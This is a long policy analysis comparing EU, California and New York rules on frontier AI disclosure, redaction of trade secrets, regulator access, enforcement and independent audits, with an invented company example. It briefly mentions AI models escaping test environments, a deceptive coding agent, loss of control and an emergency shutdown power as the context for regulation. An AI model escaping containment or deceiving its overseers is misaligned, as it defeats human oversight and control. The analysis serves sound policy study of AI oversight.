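Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The Code does not specify who judges whether publication is necessary, so in practice the company decides first. The company also does not have to publish anything about a model that is no more capable or risky than one it has already assessed. Signatories may remove sensitive material from the summaries, but a summary of a Model Report must describe, at a high level,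 the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards.

California, by contrast, requires a large developer to publish its framework and transparency report whether or not publication would reduce any risk, and officials see little more than the public does. Academics, journalists and rivals can find errors, but they have only summaries to check. The AI Office has much better evidence, but outsiders cannot tell whether it has read that evidence carefully or acted on it. They are guaranteed even less information about incidents, because the Code does not require anyone to publish incident reports, whereas California's office must at least issue an anonymised annual summary.

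A company that operates in both markets must meet both sets of rules. Europeans can read whatever it publishes under SB 53, but Californians, including state officials, have no access to the Model Report.

Outside researchers could still make some information public. Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market, unless a model is no riskier than one already assessed. The access includes the model's written reasoning, where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. If the evaluators follow certain rules, the company may not retaliate against them, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. SB 53 has nothing similar. The Code weakens this measure by letting the company select the evaluators, using criteria that it writes and publishes, and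 by not defining an adequate number.

### Who has signed, and what the others must do

The European Commission lists 21 organisations that have signed the full Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta has not signed (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are also missing from the Commission's list.

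A company that refuses to sign the Code has the same legal duties as one that signs. It must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. For xAI, this applies to transparency and copyright. The Act's chapter on *General-purpose AI models* has the same clause for systemic risk, so Meta must show that its own methods of assessing risks and reporting incidents are adequate for any of its models that pose systemic risk. The Act does not mention random samples or six-month plans, and it requires incident reports "without undue delay" instead of within a fixed number of days. Meta could therefore argue for giving the AI Office less than a signatory would.

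That argument may fail. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects providers to sign the Code or comply with its three chapters in another way. If he is right, officials judge compliance by the Code even for companies that rejected it.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

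In the first year that the duties applied, the Commission could not punish anyone for ignoring them. The AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with companies, and it still prefers to start with these. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a company to reduce a risk. It can restrict the sale of a model or require the company to withdraw or recall the model.

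The European Commission's *Article 101* page puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, that is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act's rules, intentionally or through negligence, and for refusing access to a model or giving incomplete or misleading answers, so officials can punish concealment itself. The company can respond to the preliminary findings before any fine is imposed, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the amount. The Commission must also take into account the company's commitments under the Code.

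The EU has amended the Act since these duties began, but has not weakened them. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of changes adopted in 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The package also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual images. While it was still a proposal, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that the delay would not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models. The Commission's text of the Act as of 27 July 2026 shows no change to Article 53 or to the fines.

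The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk. The requests went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), and covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In September a Commission spokesman raised the possibility of recalling models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) describes this threat as new in connection with actual incidents. By 6 December the Commission had still sent OpenAI and Anthropic only requests for information, though it was reportedly preparing formal investigations of both (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes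 loom*, 2026).

The AI Office has few people to read what the companies send. In July it had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, a Commission official told Soares. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. A panel of 60 independent experts also advises the Office. People who work with AI providers can report possible violations through the Commission's secure whistleblower tool, which is open to a wider group than the safety staff whom SB 53 protects.

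These reports and outside experts matter because the AI Office otherwise relies heavily on what companies tell it. In November 2026, several civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They urged the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results itself (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission may already legally evaluate models directly, but its 38-person safety team can evaluate only a few at a time.

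## How the laws protect trade secrets and security-sensitive information

The EU protects companies' secrets mainly by binding the AI Office to confidentiality. California and New York instead let a company remove sensitive passages before anyone outside the company, including officials, reads the document. Both approaches protect information that should stay secret, such as the layout of the defences around a model's weights. But only the EU's approach routinely lets someone outside the company read a sensitive passage and judge whether it deserved protection.

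### What companies may redact in California and New York

SB 53, as the California Legislature passed it, lets a frontier developer redact the documents it publishes when "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. A company could cite cybersecurity to hide which employees can copy its model weights, or public safety to hide a test question about growing a pathogen.

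The Act defines neither "necessary" nor "trade secret". California's *SB 1047*, vetoed in 2024, used the state Civil Code's definition of a trade secret, and a court would probably do the same for SB 53. The lack of a test for "necessary" matters more, because the company first decides what is necessary and its decision might never be reviewed.

A company that redacts a passage must describe "the character and justification" of the redaction in the published version and keep the original text for five years. For example, it might note that it removed a paragraph on network security because the text would help intruders. But the company must explain the redaction only as far as the concerns behind it permit, so if even the subject of the passage is sensitive, the note can be almost empty.

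New York's clause, in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), has nearly the same wording, including the same five grounds and five-year period. New York requires the framework to describe the company's practices "in detail", so companies may have more text to redact.

In both states, a careful company may hardly need the redaction clause. It decides how much detail to put in its framework, so it can leave out sensitive information from the start without having to note the omission, justify it or keep a fuller version on file. *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation*, published in 2025 by the law firm ZwillGen, advises companies to avoid "excessive redaction" that would make their disclosures less useful. A lawyer could follow that advice by writing a vaguer document, so the absence of redactions is weak evidence of openness.

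SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If a defence contract forbade a company to reveal how it had tested a model for military use, the company could leave those tests out of its transparency report, and this clause does not require it to disclose the omission. IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, lists exceptions to New York's law for academic research at accredited universities and for Empire AI, a research consortium in the state, but none for federal contracts.

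### Who checks a redaction

Officials in California and New York do not ordinarily check redactions, and they read the same web page as the public. SB 53 does not require companies to send the unredacted framework or transparency report to the Office of Emergency Services, the Attorney General or anyone else.

California's Attorney General could still act against an excessive redaction. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish a "compliant document", and a framework with an unnecessary redaction arguably does not comply. The Attorney General could subpoena the original under general investigative powers, and the developer should still have it because of the five-year rule. A court could then impose a penalty. A company that made up a security reason to hide an embarrassing test result might also have broken the ban on misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

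Knowing which redactions to investigate is harder, because the Attorney General can see only that text is missing and any reason the company gave for removing it. A tip would most likely come from an employee, since SB 53 protects covered employees who report violations of the Act, but few people qualify. The Act also provides only for a penalty and does not expressly let a court order the company to publish the redacted text.

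New York's Attorney General has much the same powers. IRMI points out that New York's Act creates no private right of action, so a researcher who suspected a bogus redaction could not sue under it.

New York's supervising office could try to obtain the unredacted text through its rule-making power. The relevant section mentions "the transmission of frontier AI frameworks to the office" (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429*, 2026). It does not specify the unredacted version, but the office would gain little from receiving the published one, which it could download.

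Such a rule could expose full frameworks to public disclosure. New York's law exempts incident reports and internal-use reports from freedom-of-information requests, but not frameworks, so the office would have to rely on the state's general exemptions to protect them. In *Law-Gisiko vs. New York City Housing Authority* (2025), the judge noted that courts read these exemptions narrowly and that the agency must prove that one applies. Companies can win such cases. In a decision published by FindLaw, an appeals court upheld a ruling that releasing redacted information would cause substantial competitive injury. But a company would have to hand over its full framework without knowing how a later dispute would end, so it would probably fight the rule.

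Legislators had already drafted ways to check a company's redactions. SB 1047 would have exempted the Attorney General's full copy of a safety protocol from public-records requests, so an official could have checked the redactions without making the company's secrets public. It would also have given independent auditors whatever unredacted material they needed. New York's original bill had a similar check, and SB 53 still had a section on third-party audits in August 2025, according to Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework* (2025). The final laws include none of these checks. A need for secrecy does not easily explain their absence, since giving an official a confidential copy would have revealed nothing to rivals or thieves.

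| | California and New York | SB 1047 (vetoed) | EU Code, public summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grounds for removing text | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, US national security, compliance with federal or state law | Trade secrets, public safety, information that state or federal law makes confidential | Keeping safety and security measures effective, protecting "sensitive commercial information" |
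| Test | "Necessary" | "Reasonably necessary" | None stated |
| Must the company mark and explain the gap? | Yes, as far as its reasons allow | No express duty | No |
| Who can check the gap against the full text? | The Attorney General, after a subpoena or in a lawsuit | The Attorney General on request, and auditors | The AI Office, which receives the full text |

### What state officials must keep confidential

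A second set of rules covers the information that companies send to state officials. SB 53 exempts three kinds of document from the California Public Records Act: critical safety incident reports, companies' reports on the risks of internal use, and reports from covered employees. California's constitution requires legislators to justify any such limit on public access. Their stated reason, which does not mention trade secrets, is that releasing these documents could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident.

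The exemption is much wider than that reason requires. It covers each report as a whole, including harmless parts such as the date. It also never expires, so an incident report will still be exempt decades after the company has retired the model and fixed the fault. The exemption lets officials refuse a request, but does not itself forbid them to speak.

Internal-use reports get extra protection. The Office of Emergency Services must take "all necessary precautions" to restrict them to staff with "a specific need to know". That phrase comes from the handling of classified information, but the Act does not require clearances and sets no penalty for officials who leak. New York's rule, in the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), is slightly looser, requiring the office there to take "all reasonable precautions" to restrict access to staff "authorized to know". Neither state applies its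 access rule to incident reports.

New York's public-records exemption appears to contain a drafting mistake. It covers internal-use reports made under section 1421 of the state's business law, but the duty to make those reports is in section 1422. The matching cross-reference in California's Act is correct, so New York's drafters probably copied it and then moved the duty without updating the reference. A court would probably still apply the exemption as legislators intended, but a journalist seeking the reports could argue that it doesn't cover them.

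The ownership statements that large developers file in New York could be easier to obtain than their incident and internal-use reports, because the exemption for those reports does not cover the statements. A privately held company must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. The office must leave contact details out of the list of developers it publishes.

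Officials in California and New York may pass some reports to other parts of government. California's officials must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, while New York's office "may consider" the same risks. Reports that New York's office shares stay exempt from disclosure under the state's freedom-of-information law, but a state cannot control how a federal agency or another state treats its copy. If states began exchanging these reports, as Narayan proposes, the reports' confidentiality would depend on the most open records law among those states.

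This material can reach the public mainly through the annual reports, and both states restrict what those reports may contain. California's report on incidents must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. From January 2027 the Attorney General must also produce an anonymised annual report on what covered employees have reported. The same limits apply to that report, with added protection for the employees' identities. Companies may choose whether to redact their own documents, but these officials must leave out a trade secret even if the public has a strong interest in knowing it.

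Anonymity further limits the detail in the reports, because only a handful of companies build frontier models and a sentence about one stolen model or one deceptive coding agent could reveal which company was involved. New York's first report is not due until January 2028, but it may include any information the office considers relevant to frontier model safety. That could cover general findings from the internal-use summaries, which California's incident report cannot include.

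### How EU officials must treat what they receive

Articles 53(7) and 55(3) of the EU AI Act apply the confidentiality rules in Article 78 to everything that companies hand over about their models. The Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps to apply the Act must protect trade secrets, source code, national security interests, ongoing investigations and classified information. They may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for their work, must store it securely, and must delete it as soon as they no longer need it.

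The European Commission's *Transparency Chapter*, part of the Code of Practice, requires the AI Office to state the legal basis and purpose of each request for a model's basic documentation. The protection for trade secrets also covers the information given to businesses that build on the model.

Signatories of the Code must keep detailed documentation on a model for at least ten years after it goes on the market, twice as long as the state laws require for redacted text. If a fault appears in year six, the AI Office may already have deleted its copy under the deletion rule, leaving the company with the only copy of evidence the office had read.

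Article 78 still lets authorities issue warnings, so the AI Office could tell the public that a model was dangerous without publishing the file behind the warning. It can also share confidential material with regulators outside the EU that have signed a suitable confidentiality arrangement. The protection of trade secrets has exceptions taken from the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive, including one for whistleblowing in the public interest. Anyone in the EU can also ask the Commission for documents under a general access law. The Commission can refuse in order to protect commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The state exemptions for incident and internal-use reports have no such override.

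Lawyers disagree about whether companies can use Article 78 to withhold information from the regulator. The Maltese lawyer Ian Gauci (2025) argues in *Secrecy Without Oversight* that they can. In his view, the phrase "strictly necessary" sets a high bar for officials, while a company can claim secrecy with little evidence and force officials to litigate before seeing anything. He proposes giving companies 30 days to justify a claim, after which the regulator would automatically get access in a secure setting.

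Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, argue instead that Article 78 limits what authorities may pass on but leaves intact the company's duty to disclose to them. Their reading fits the text better. Gauci quotes a phrase about hindering enforcement that does not appear in the Article, and he wrote a year before the Commission could fine companies for incomplete answers. He is right, though, that the Article sets no deadline or procedure for settling disputes over secrecy, and a company with good lawyers could use that to delay disclosure.

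Both articles rely on a February 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A credit-scoring company had cited trade secrecy when it refused to explain an automated decision to the person it concerned. The Court held that a court or supervisory authority, not the company, must weigh the secret against the person's rights, case by case. The ruling concerned data protection law. Margoni and King expect its reasoning to extend to AI models, but no court has yet applied it to the AI Act's rules for those models.

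### Full access for the AI Office, and its exceptions

Signatories of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* agree to give the EU's AI Office unredacted access to their frameworks and Model Reports, under Measures 1.4 and 7.7 of the safety and security chapter. They therefore cannot withhold any part of these documents from the Office as a trade secret, which is a large concession from companies that guard their training methods closely. They can send Model Reports through a secure channel that the Office specifies.

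The Code allows redactions in Model Reports only when national security laws require them, but these need not be the laws of EU countries. If the US government classified a test result, an American company could leave it out of the report. A company's own judgment that a passage is sensitive would not be enough, whereas SB 53 lets a company invoke national security on its own assessment.

Two smaller exceptions could also keep evidence from the Office. Companies must include reports by outside evaluators only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, so a restrictive contract with a testing firm could exclude that firm's findings. Companies may also redact incident reports where other EU law requires it, for example to protect a victim's personal data.

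### What companies may remove from public documents in Europe

When signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, Measure 10.2 lets them remove anything that would weaken their safety or security measures, along with "sensitive commercial information". That phrase is broader than "trade secrets". A disappointing test result might not qualify as a trade secret, but a company could easily call it commercially sensitive. The company also does not have to show readers where it has removed something.

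The AI Office can compare the summary with the full text, so it would notice if a company had removed an inconvenient finding. It would have a harder time punishing the company, because the duty to publish a summary comes from the voluntary Code, and the Act does not require companies to publish their frameworks.

The sharpest dispute over trade secrets concerns the public summary of training content that the Act requires. According to a recital (an explanatory passage at the start of the Act), the summary should be comprehensive in scope but not technically detailed. In its template, the Commission asks for more detail about public datasets than about private ones.

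Margoni and King doubt that much of this information is secret in the legal sense. Collections such as Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, consist of material that anyone can find. The valuable secret is more likely to be how a company selects and filters its data, which the template does not require it to disclose. A rival could rarely work this out from a list of datasets, because many different filters could produce similar collections. Margoni and King accept that some specialised datasets could qualify as trade secrets, such as annotated medical images or a company's logs of how people use its products.

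Their main worry is that the company decides how general its description should be, and no independent body reviews that choice before publication. They call this "self-certified opacity". They want the company to have to prove that a detail is secret, and an authority to decide, recording its reasons so that a court could review them. The same remedy would suit the redaction clauses in the California and New York laws, under which the company also certifies its own secrets and officials do not even have a full copy.

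### An invented example

Larkfield is an invented American company that sells its models in Europe and the United States and has signed the EU Code. Its internal safety framework contains four sensitive passages:

- **A capability threshold.** Larkfield will add safeguards once a model helps people with a basic biology degree complete 60% of the steps in making a dangerous pathogen.
- **A biology test result.** With help from Larkfield's newest model, such people completed 45% of the steps. The passage lists the steps.
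- **The layout of defences around the model weights.** It shows which servers hold the weights, which accounts can copy them and where the alarms are.
- **A new training method.** It reaches the same capability with a third of the usual computing power.

The table assumes that Larkfield uses every carve-out to which it has a reasonable claim.

| Passage | Public in California and New York | State officials | Public in the EU | AI Office |
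| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability threshold | The threshold, perhaps in general terms | The same as the public | A summary, if publication is necessary to assess or reduce risk | The exact threshold, the reasons for it and a forecast of when a model will cross it |
| Biology test result | A summary of the test and its result, without the list of steps | The same as the public | A high-level description, on the same condition | The score, the tasks, the method and at least five random samples |
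| Layout of defences | A general account of security practices, and a note that details are missing | The same as the public | A general account at most | The full layout |
| New training method | A note that a passage on training is missing as a trade secret | The same as the public | Nothing, and no note | The full passage, and a summary in the Model Report if the method materially changes the risks |

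Most of these redactions are reasonable, because nobody outside Larkfield except a regulator needs a map of its alarms or a list of steps towards a pathogen. Larkfield would struggle to justify also redacting the 60% figure, which would not help a thief or a terrorist.

The training method shows why a regulator may need to see a genuine trade secret. Suppose Larkfield's framework calls for a safety test each time training passes a fixed amount of computing power. With the new method, a model has had three times as much effective computing power by the time it reaches the first test. The AI Office can read the two passages together and ask Larkfield to test earlier. A Californian official who reads only that a trade secret has been left out has no reason to suspect that the schedule is out of date.

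Suppose Larkfield also admits in the passage on defences that 40 outside contractors can copy the weights without setting off an alarm. Larkfield redacts this admission along with the rest and cites cybersecurity, which is partly justified because it could help a thief. The AI Office would read the admission and could require Larkfield to fix the problem. But Article 78 allows the Office to share confidential material only with foreign regulators that have signed a confidentiality arrangement, so it could not send the passage to California's regulators without one. California's Attorney General would probably learn of the weakness only if one of Larkfield's safety staff reported it.

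## The case for publication and the case for outside verification

People who want less secrecy disagree about how much a company's own documents can achieve. Some think publication is an effective check, because a company that has put its promises and test results in writing can be held to them. Others think only outsiders with access to the models and the evidence can check a company.

Defenders and critics of SB 53 both appeal to the California Report's "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose information and independent people check it. Defenders stress Bommasani and colleagues' point in the report that transparency is a foundation for accountability, while critics stress their caveat that it is often not enough by itself.

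### How publication is supposed to work

The argument for publication starts with past cases of corporate secrecy. Cigarette makers' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but they stressed doubt in public. Bommasani and colleagues describe how lawsuits eventually forced the evidence out and led to a settlement in 1998, more than 40 years after strong evidence linked smoking to lung cancer. They also describe how ExxonMobil called climate projections speculative while its own researchers modelled global warming accurately. In both cases, a duty to disclose could have given the public and lawmakers the evidence much sooner.

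SB 53 is meant to prevent a repeat, partly by making published promises enforceable. As Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) explain in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, the law lets a company choose its methods but then requires it to follow them. Senator Scott Wiener argued that this would put companies on an equal footing. When promises are voluntary, a company that spends three months on extra safeguards can lose customers to a rival that quietly skips them, but under SB 53 the rival risks a penalty. The footing is still only partly equal, because each company has to keep only its own promises.

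The ban on false statements works together with the duty to publish. A cigarette maker that had confirmed the link with cancer could have avoided lying by keeping quiet. A large frontier developer must summarize its risk assessments when it releases a model, so if a test goes badly, it has to disclose the result or risk a penalty for hiding it. It could also avoid both by writing a summary too vague to be false, as critics of the law expect.

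Publication also lets outsiders compare companies. If one developer pays outside biologists to test its models and another does not, journalists and customers can ask why. Bommasani and colleagues want most disclosure to be public because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to spot harm, and governments have few staff. They add that public disclosure would leave a company with poor practices more exposed to lawsuits. They hope it will lead to a "race to the top" in safety, but say this requires someone to verify what companies disclose. Without verification, a company could appear safer than its competitors by writing a better report, even if its tests were no better.

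A published safety policy gives employees a standard for judging their employer. An employee who saw a company release a model in breach of its own policy might once have had nothing illegal to report, a gap that Bommasani and colleagues noticed in existing whistleblower laws. SB 53 makes such a breach unlawful for large developers, so California's general whistleblower law should now protect any employee who reports it, including people outside the safety team. But this works only if the policy makes specific promises, such as having outside biologists test every model, because an engineer can't tell when a company has broken a promise to test "as appropriate".

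Finally, transparency laws give lawmakers evidence before they regulate further. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53* (2025), quoted the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on thin evidence may write useless rules, but if they wait for better evidence, they may be unprepared when the harm comes. SB 53 addresses this by imposing a fairly light duty now, so that lawmakers can use what they learn to write better rules later. From 2027, for instance, the state's Department of Technology must report every year on whether the law still covers the right models and companies.

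### What the Carnegie report recommends

Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, develop this argument in light of SB 53's first year. They call the law a "critical first step" and do not think it should be the last. They recommend that California:

- strengthen its capacity to evaluate and assess models;
- ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents;
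- prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research and may then advance very quickly.

They also argue that early decisions about how to apply SB 53, such as how detailed a safety framework should be, will shape the state's approach for years.

According to Ziosi and colleagues, the approach behind SB 53 empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims. That description fits the California Report better than it fits the Act, which gives officials no express right to read unredacted frameworks or test a model.

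The works that argue for publication also share several authors. Scott Singer was a lead writer of the California Report, co-wrote the 2025 commentary on SB 53 and led the writing of the Carnegie report. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the California Report, contributed to the Carnegie report and has since joined Anthropic. Agreement among these works is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

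### Why a company's own documents might not check it

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, made the opposing case in November 2025 in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*. Its main complaint is that the Act does not require a company to promise anything worthwhile. A company could publish a framework admitting that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. If the company found a serious risk in a model already in use, the Act itself would not require it to reduce that risk. The company could also drop an inconvenient promise by publishing a new version of the framework.

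A large company would probably be too embarrassed to publish the framework that ARI imagines, but it could get much the same freedom from careful wording. Compare two promises:

- "Three outside biologists will test every model for at least two weeks before release."
- "We will carry out appropriate testing before release, consulting experts where needed."

Either sentence would satisfy California, which requires only that a company describe its "approach" to testing. A company could easily break the first promise but could hardly ever break the second. Making promises enforceable, which is the feature supporters value most, therefore gives companies a reason to promise less.

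California's legislators considered a partial remedy in SB 53. The version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July 2025 required companies to describe their procedures "in specific detail" and to explain how far outsiders could reproduce their assessments. It would also have made them publish how much access their outside testers got, whether those testers were independent, and what limits the companies had placed on what the testers could disclose. On outside evaluation, the final Act requires companies to disclose only the extent to which evaluators took part.

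Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that companies have already responded to the incentive. The example given is Anthropic, which wrote a thin framework for SB 53 alongside its more detailed voluntary one.

Even a precise promise is of little use if nobody notices when the company breaks it. A company that promised 1,000 test runs and carried out 200 could falsely report that it had completed its testing, and the public would have no way of knowing. ARI expects enforcement to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, which would tend to catch only fairly egregious cases.

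### How a reporting duty can discourage testing

Disclosure laws could also lead companies to learn less about their own models. Arnold and Llerena (2026) make this argument in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written for the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank. If a company has to report only what its risk assessments find, and the law sets no minimum for those assessments, the company has a reason to skip them or do them badly.

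Suppose a company has a new internal model. A month of hard testing has a 40% chance of revealing a dangerous ability, and a two-day test has a 5% chance. The model is equally dangerous either way, but the short test costs less and is one-eighth as likely to produce a finding that the company has to report. SB 53 creates this incentive to test less when models are used internally, because the state receives a summary of "any assessment" and a company that makes no assessment has nothing to summarize.

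The company's safety framework should limit this because it has to cover internal use, but a two-day test may satisfy a vague framework. The ban on false statements does not solve the problem either, because a company that has barely looked can often truthfully say it has found no evidence of danger. A disclosure law might have stopped cigarette makers from hiding their research, but it might also have discouraged them from doing that research.

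Some evidence from inside the industry suggests that companies feel pressure to conclude that their models are safe. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design Anthropic's original framework, said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. A different finding could have obliged Anthropic to slow down while its rivals kept going. Gallagher, who relays this account, adds that Karnofsky did not believe the pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. The account shows that companies can have strong reasons to want a reassuring result. But this pressure came from the consequences of crossing a threshold, not from a duty to report, so the account doesn't show how much reporting duties add to it. Companies also have reasons to test thoroughly, such as avoiding accidents and lawsuits.

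Arnold and Llerena want governments to set minimum requirements for risk assessments rather than ask for less information. That would stop a company from reducing its reporting by testing less. They also favour reports at regular intervals. The evaluation organisation METR has argued that regular reports remove a company's reason to rush its tests before a launch. Companies could anonymise and combine some reports so that none of them suffers for having found a problem. Officials would have the power to investigate and to update the reporting rules, and outside auditors would help gather the facts. Arnold and Llerena would also shift the focus from released models to unreleased ones, such as one of the models involved in the Hugging Face breach.

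### What supporters of mandatory audits propose

Some support for audits comes from the industry. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it was time to "go beyond transparency". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 813* (2026), quotes his proposal to regulate frontier models as the United States regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would test the most powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

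Anthropic published a more detailed plan alongside the essay. Developers would have to engage an evaluator with no financial interest in them. The evaluator would read the full risk report, get access to the most capable models and question the company. It would then publish a review of the company's evidence and conclusions, and judge whether each redaction was appropriate. Under SB 53, nobody outside the company routinely does this. The evaluator would have to keep trade secrets confidential but could publish most criticisms freely. A company's request for such scrutiny of itself is notable, although a developer that already tests heavily would also face a smaller extra cost than its rivals.

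An audit is only as useful as the standard it applies. The audits that legislators dropped from SB 53 in 2025 would have checked whether companies followed their own protocols, so a company that had promised only "appropriate testing" would almost always have passed. Gallagher therefore wants someone other than the company to write the standards, as in American accounting, where an independent board of experts writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government would decide what outcomes it wanted and licensed private bodies would compete to develop methods for achieving them.

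In *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Johnson (2026) names conflicts of interest and the difficulty of auditing a general-purpose technology as problems with outside audits. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. Frontier models are also harder to audit than financial accounts, because accountants know what a set of accounts should contain, but nobody has a complete list of what a frontier model can do. In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter supporting standards for independent evaluators.

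California has started to build an auditing system but does not yet require anyone to use it. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a class of state-approved auditors, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and sets rules for their independence. Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that neither law requires developers to be audited. The register does not start until 2029.

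Newsom went further on 18 November, when he released recommendations under which the state, "not companies themselves", would set baseline safety standards. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes mandatory independent testing during a model's training, development and deployment. The state could also limit recursive self-improvement and order an emergency shutdown. Johnson's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that the shutdown power would apply if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. Hadfield was one of the four experts who advised on them. The recommendations are not law, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing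 as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### The evidence dilemma and the "first step"

Defenders of SB 53 reply that its lack of fixed standards is a strength. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who advised on the Carnegie report and now works at OpenAI, has argued that the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. A list of required tests written in 2024 might have focused on chatbots and left out agents that break out of their test environments. Auditors were also scarce, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection delayed the audits in the 2025 bill to give the auditing industry time to grow. Even a vague framework shows customers and legislators that the company would not commit to more.

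But if companies publish vague reports and do little testing, lawmakers who wait for better evidence will mostly receive reassurance. Bommasani and colleagues add that developers alone cannot fully understand the risks of their models, so even an honest company's disclosures would leave gaps that outside testers could help fill.

The evidence dilemma is a good reason not to fix detailed safety thresholds too early, but a much weaker reason to keep independent testers out. A legislature could require companies to give testers access, and require the testers' findings to be published, before it decided how safe a model must be. It would then have more evidence for that decision than companies' summaries could provide.

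The two sides are closer on whether SB 53 is a useful first step. ARI agrees that it is useful as a first step for California, whose legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can easily return to the subject. It objects to copying SB 53 into federal law, because Congress might then leave a weak standard in place for years. ARI preferred the original version of New York's RAISE Act, before its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models was removed.

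Later events give some support to the "first step" argument. Illinois added audits to a law modelled partly on SB 53, and Newsom proposed much stronger rules less than 14 months after signing SB 53. But his office justified the new proposals by pointing to dozens of incidents in which models had escaped test environments, not to anything companies had disclosed under SB 53. The Hugging Face breach, for example, became public through the victim's announcement and OpenAI's voluntary account. California might therefore have proposed stronger rules even without SB 53.

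### What would settle the disagreement

Both sides agree that companies should publish more and that publication alone is not enough. They disagree about how much outsiders learn from company documents, how candid companies are when nobody can check, and whether disclosure laws cover unreleased models.

| Point of dispute | Would favour publication | Would favour outside verification |
| --- | --- | --- |
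| How much company documents reveal | Frameworks become more specific with each version, and outsiders use them to catch a breach | Companies replace numbers and named tests with general language |
| Whether companies are candid | Independent testers with full access reach the same conclusions as the companies | Testers find dangers that the companies missed, played down or did not test for |
| Whether the laws reach unreleased models | Officials learn about a dangerous internal model from a company's summary in time to act | Officials first hear about it from a victim, a leak or the press |

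Anyone can investigate the first point by comparing successive frameworks. The third is harder for the public to judge because the summaries of internal risks are confidential. If a summary helped officials prevent an accident, the public might never find out.

Candour is the hardest quality to judge from published documents. A company that tested for two days and a company that tested for a month can both report that they found no serious danger, and only someone with access to the tests can tell which report rests on more thorough work. So even people who think publication is enough would need some outside verification to prove it. The EU's AI Office can already check part of what companies publish against their files, but it has to keep those files confidential. In the United States, the annual audits that begin in Illinois in 2028 should regularly test whether publication is enough, if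 the auditors get enough access. If the audits mostly confirm what companies have published, the case for adding them elsewhere will be weaker.

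## The case against mandated disclosure

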